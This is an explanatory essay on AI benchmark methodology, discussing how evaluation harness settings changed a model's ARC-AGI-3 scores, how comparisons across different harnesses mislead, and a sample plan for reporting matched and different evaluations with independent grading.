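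The best argument for testing a model with its provider's own features is that this resembles ordinary use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public puzzles. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of removing old messages, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending its own interface, but a customer who uses that interface would want to know the higher score.

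OpenAI also says that it trains its models with retained reasoning, so a training mismatch could explain part of the gap, though neither organisation has shown this. A model that retains its earlier plans should do better at a long puzzle whether or not it was trained that way. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train a second version of the model without retained reasoning and test both versions in both harnesses.

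A comparison between models can be badly distorted if it doesn't say which harness each model used. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a lead of 92.1 points. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that its own coverage had made the same comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's lead is 54.9 points. ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately and labels each one.

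### Reporting both

Developers who train their own models can do the same by running one evaluation that matches training and another that differs from it in ways they choose, then scoring the untrained and trained models in both. The plan below is for the invented agent that answers questions about company accounts.

| Part | Matched evaluation | Different evaluation | Reason for the difference |
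|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | New, in the training layout | New, in other layouts | Companies lay out accounts differently |
| Prompt | Training prompt | Prompts written by users | Users won't know the training prompt |
| Tools and limits | Same as in training | Same as in training | None intended |
| Grading | Training grader and an independent one | Training grader and an independent one | None intended |

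If the developer can't give a reason for a difference between the training and evaluation environments, it is probably an accident and should be removed. Scoring the model with both the training grader and the evaluation grader shows whether a gain depends on the training grader's errors. It's best to write the evaluation plan before seeing any scores, because it is easy to call a difference unfair once it has produced a bad result.

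Suppose training raises the score by 30 points in an evaluation that matches the training environment and by 12 points in one with different questions and prompts. The developer can report that training worked on familiar questions and that a smaller gain remained when the questions and prompts changed. To learn which change reduced the gain, the developer would have to test them one at a time.
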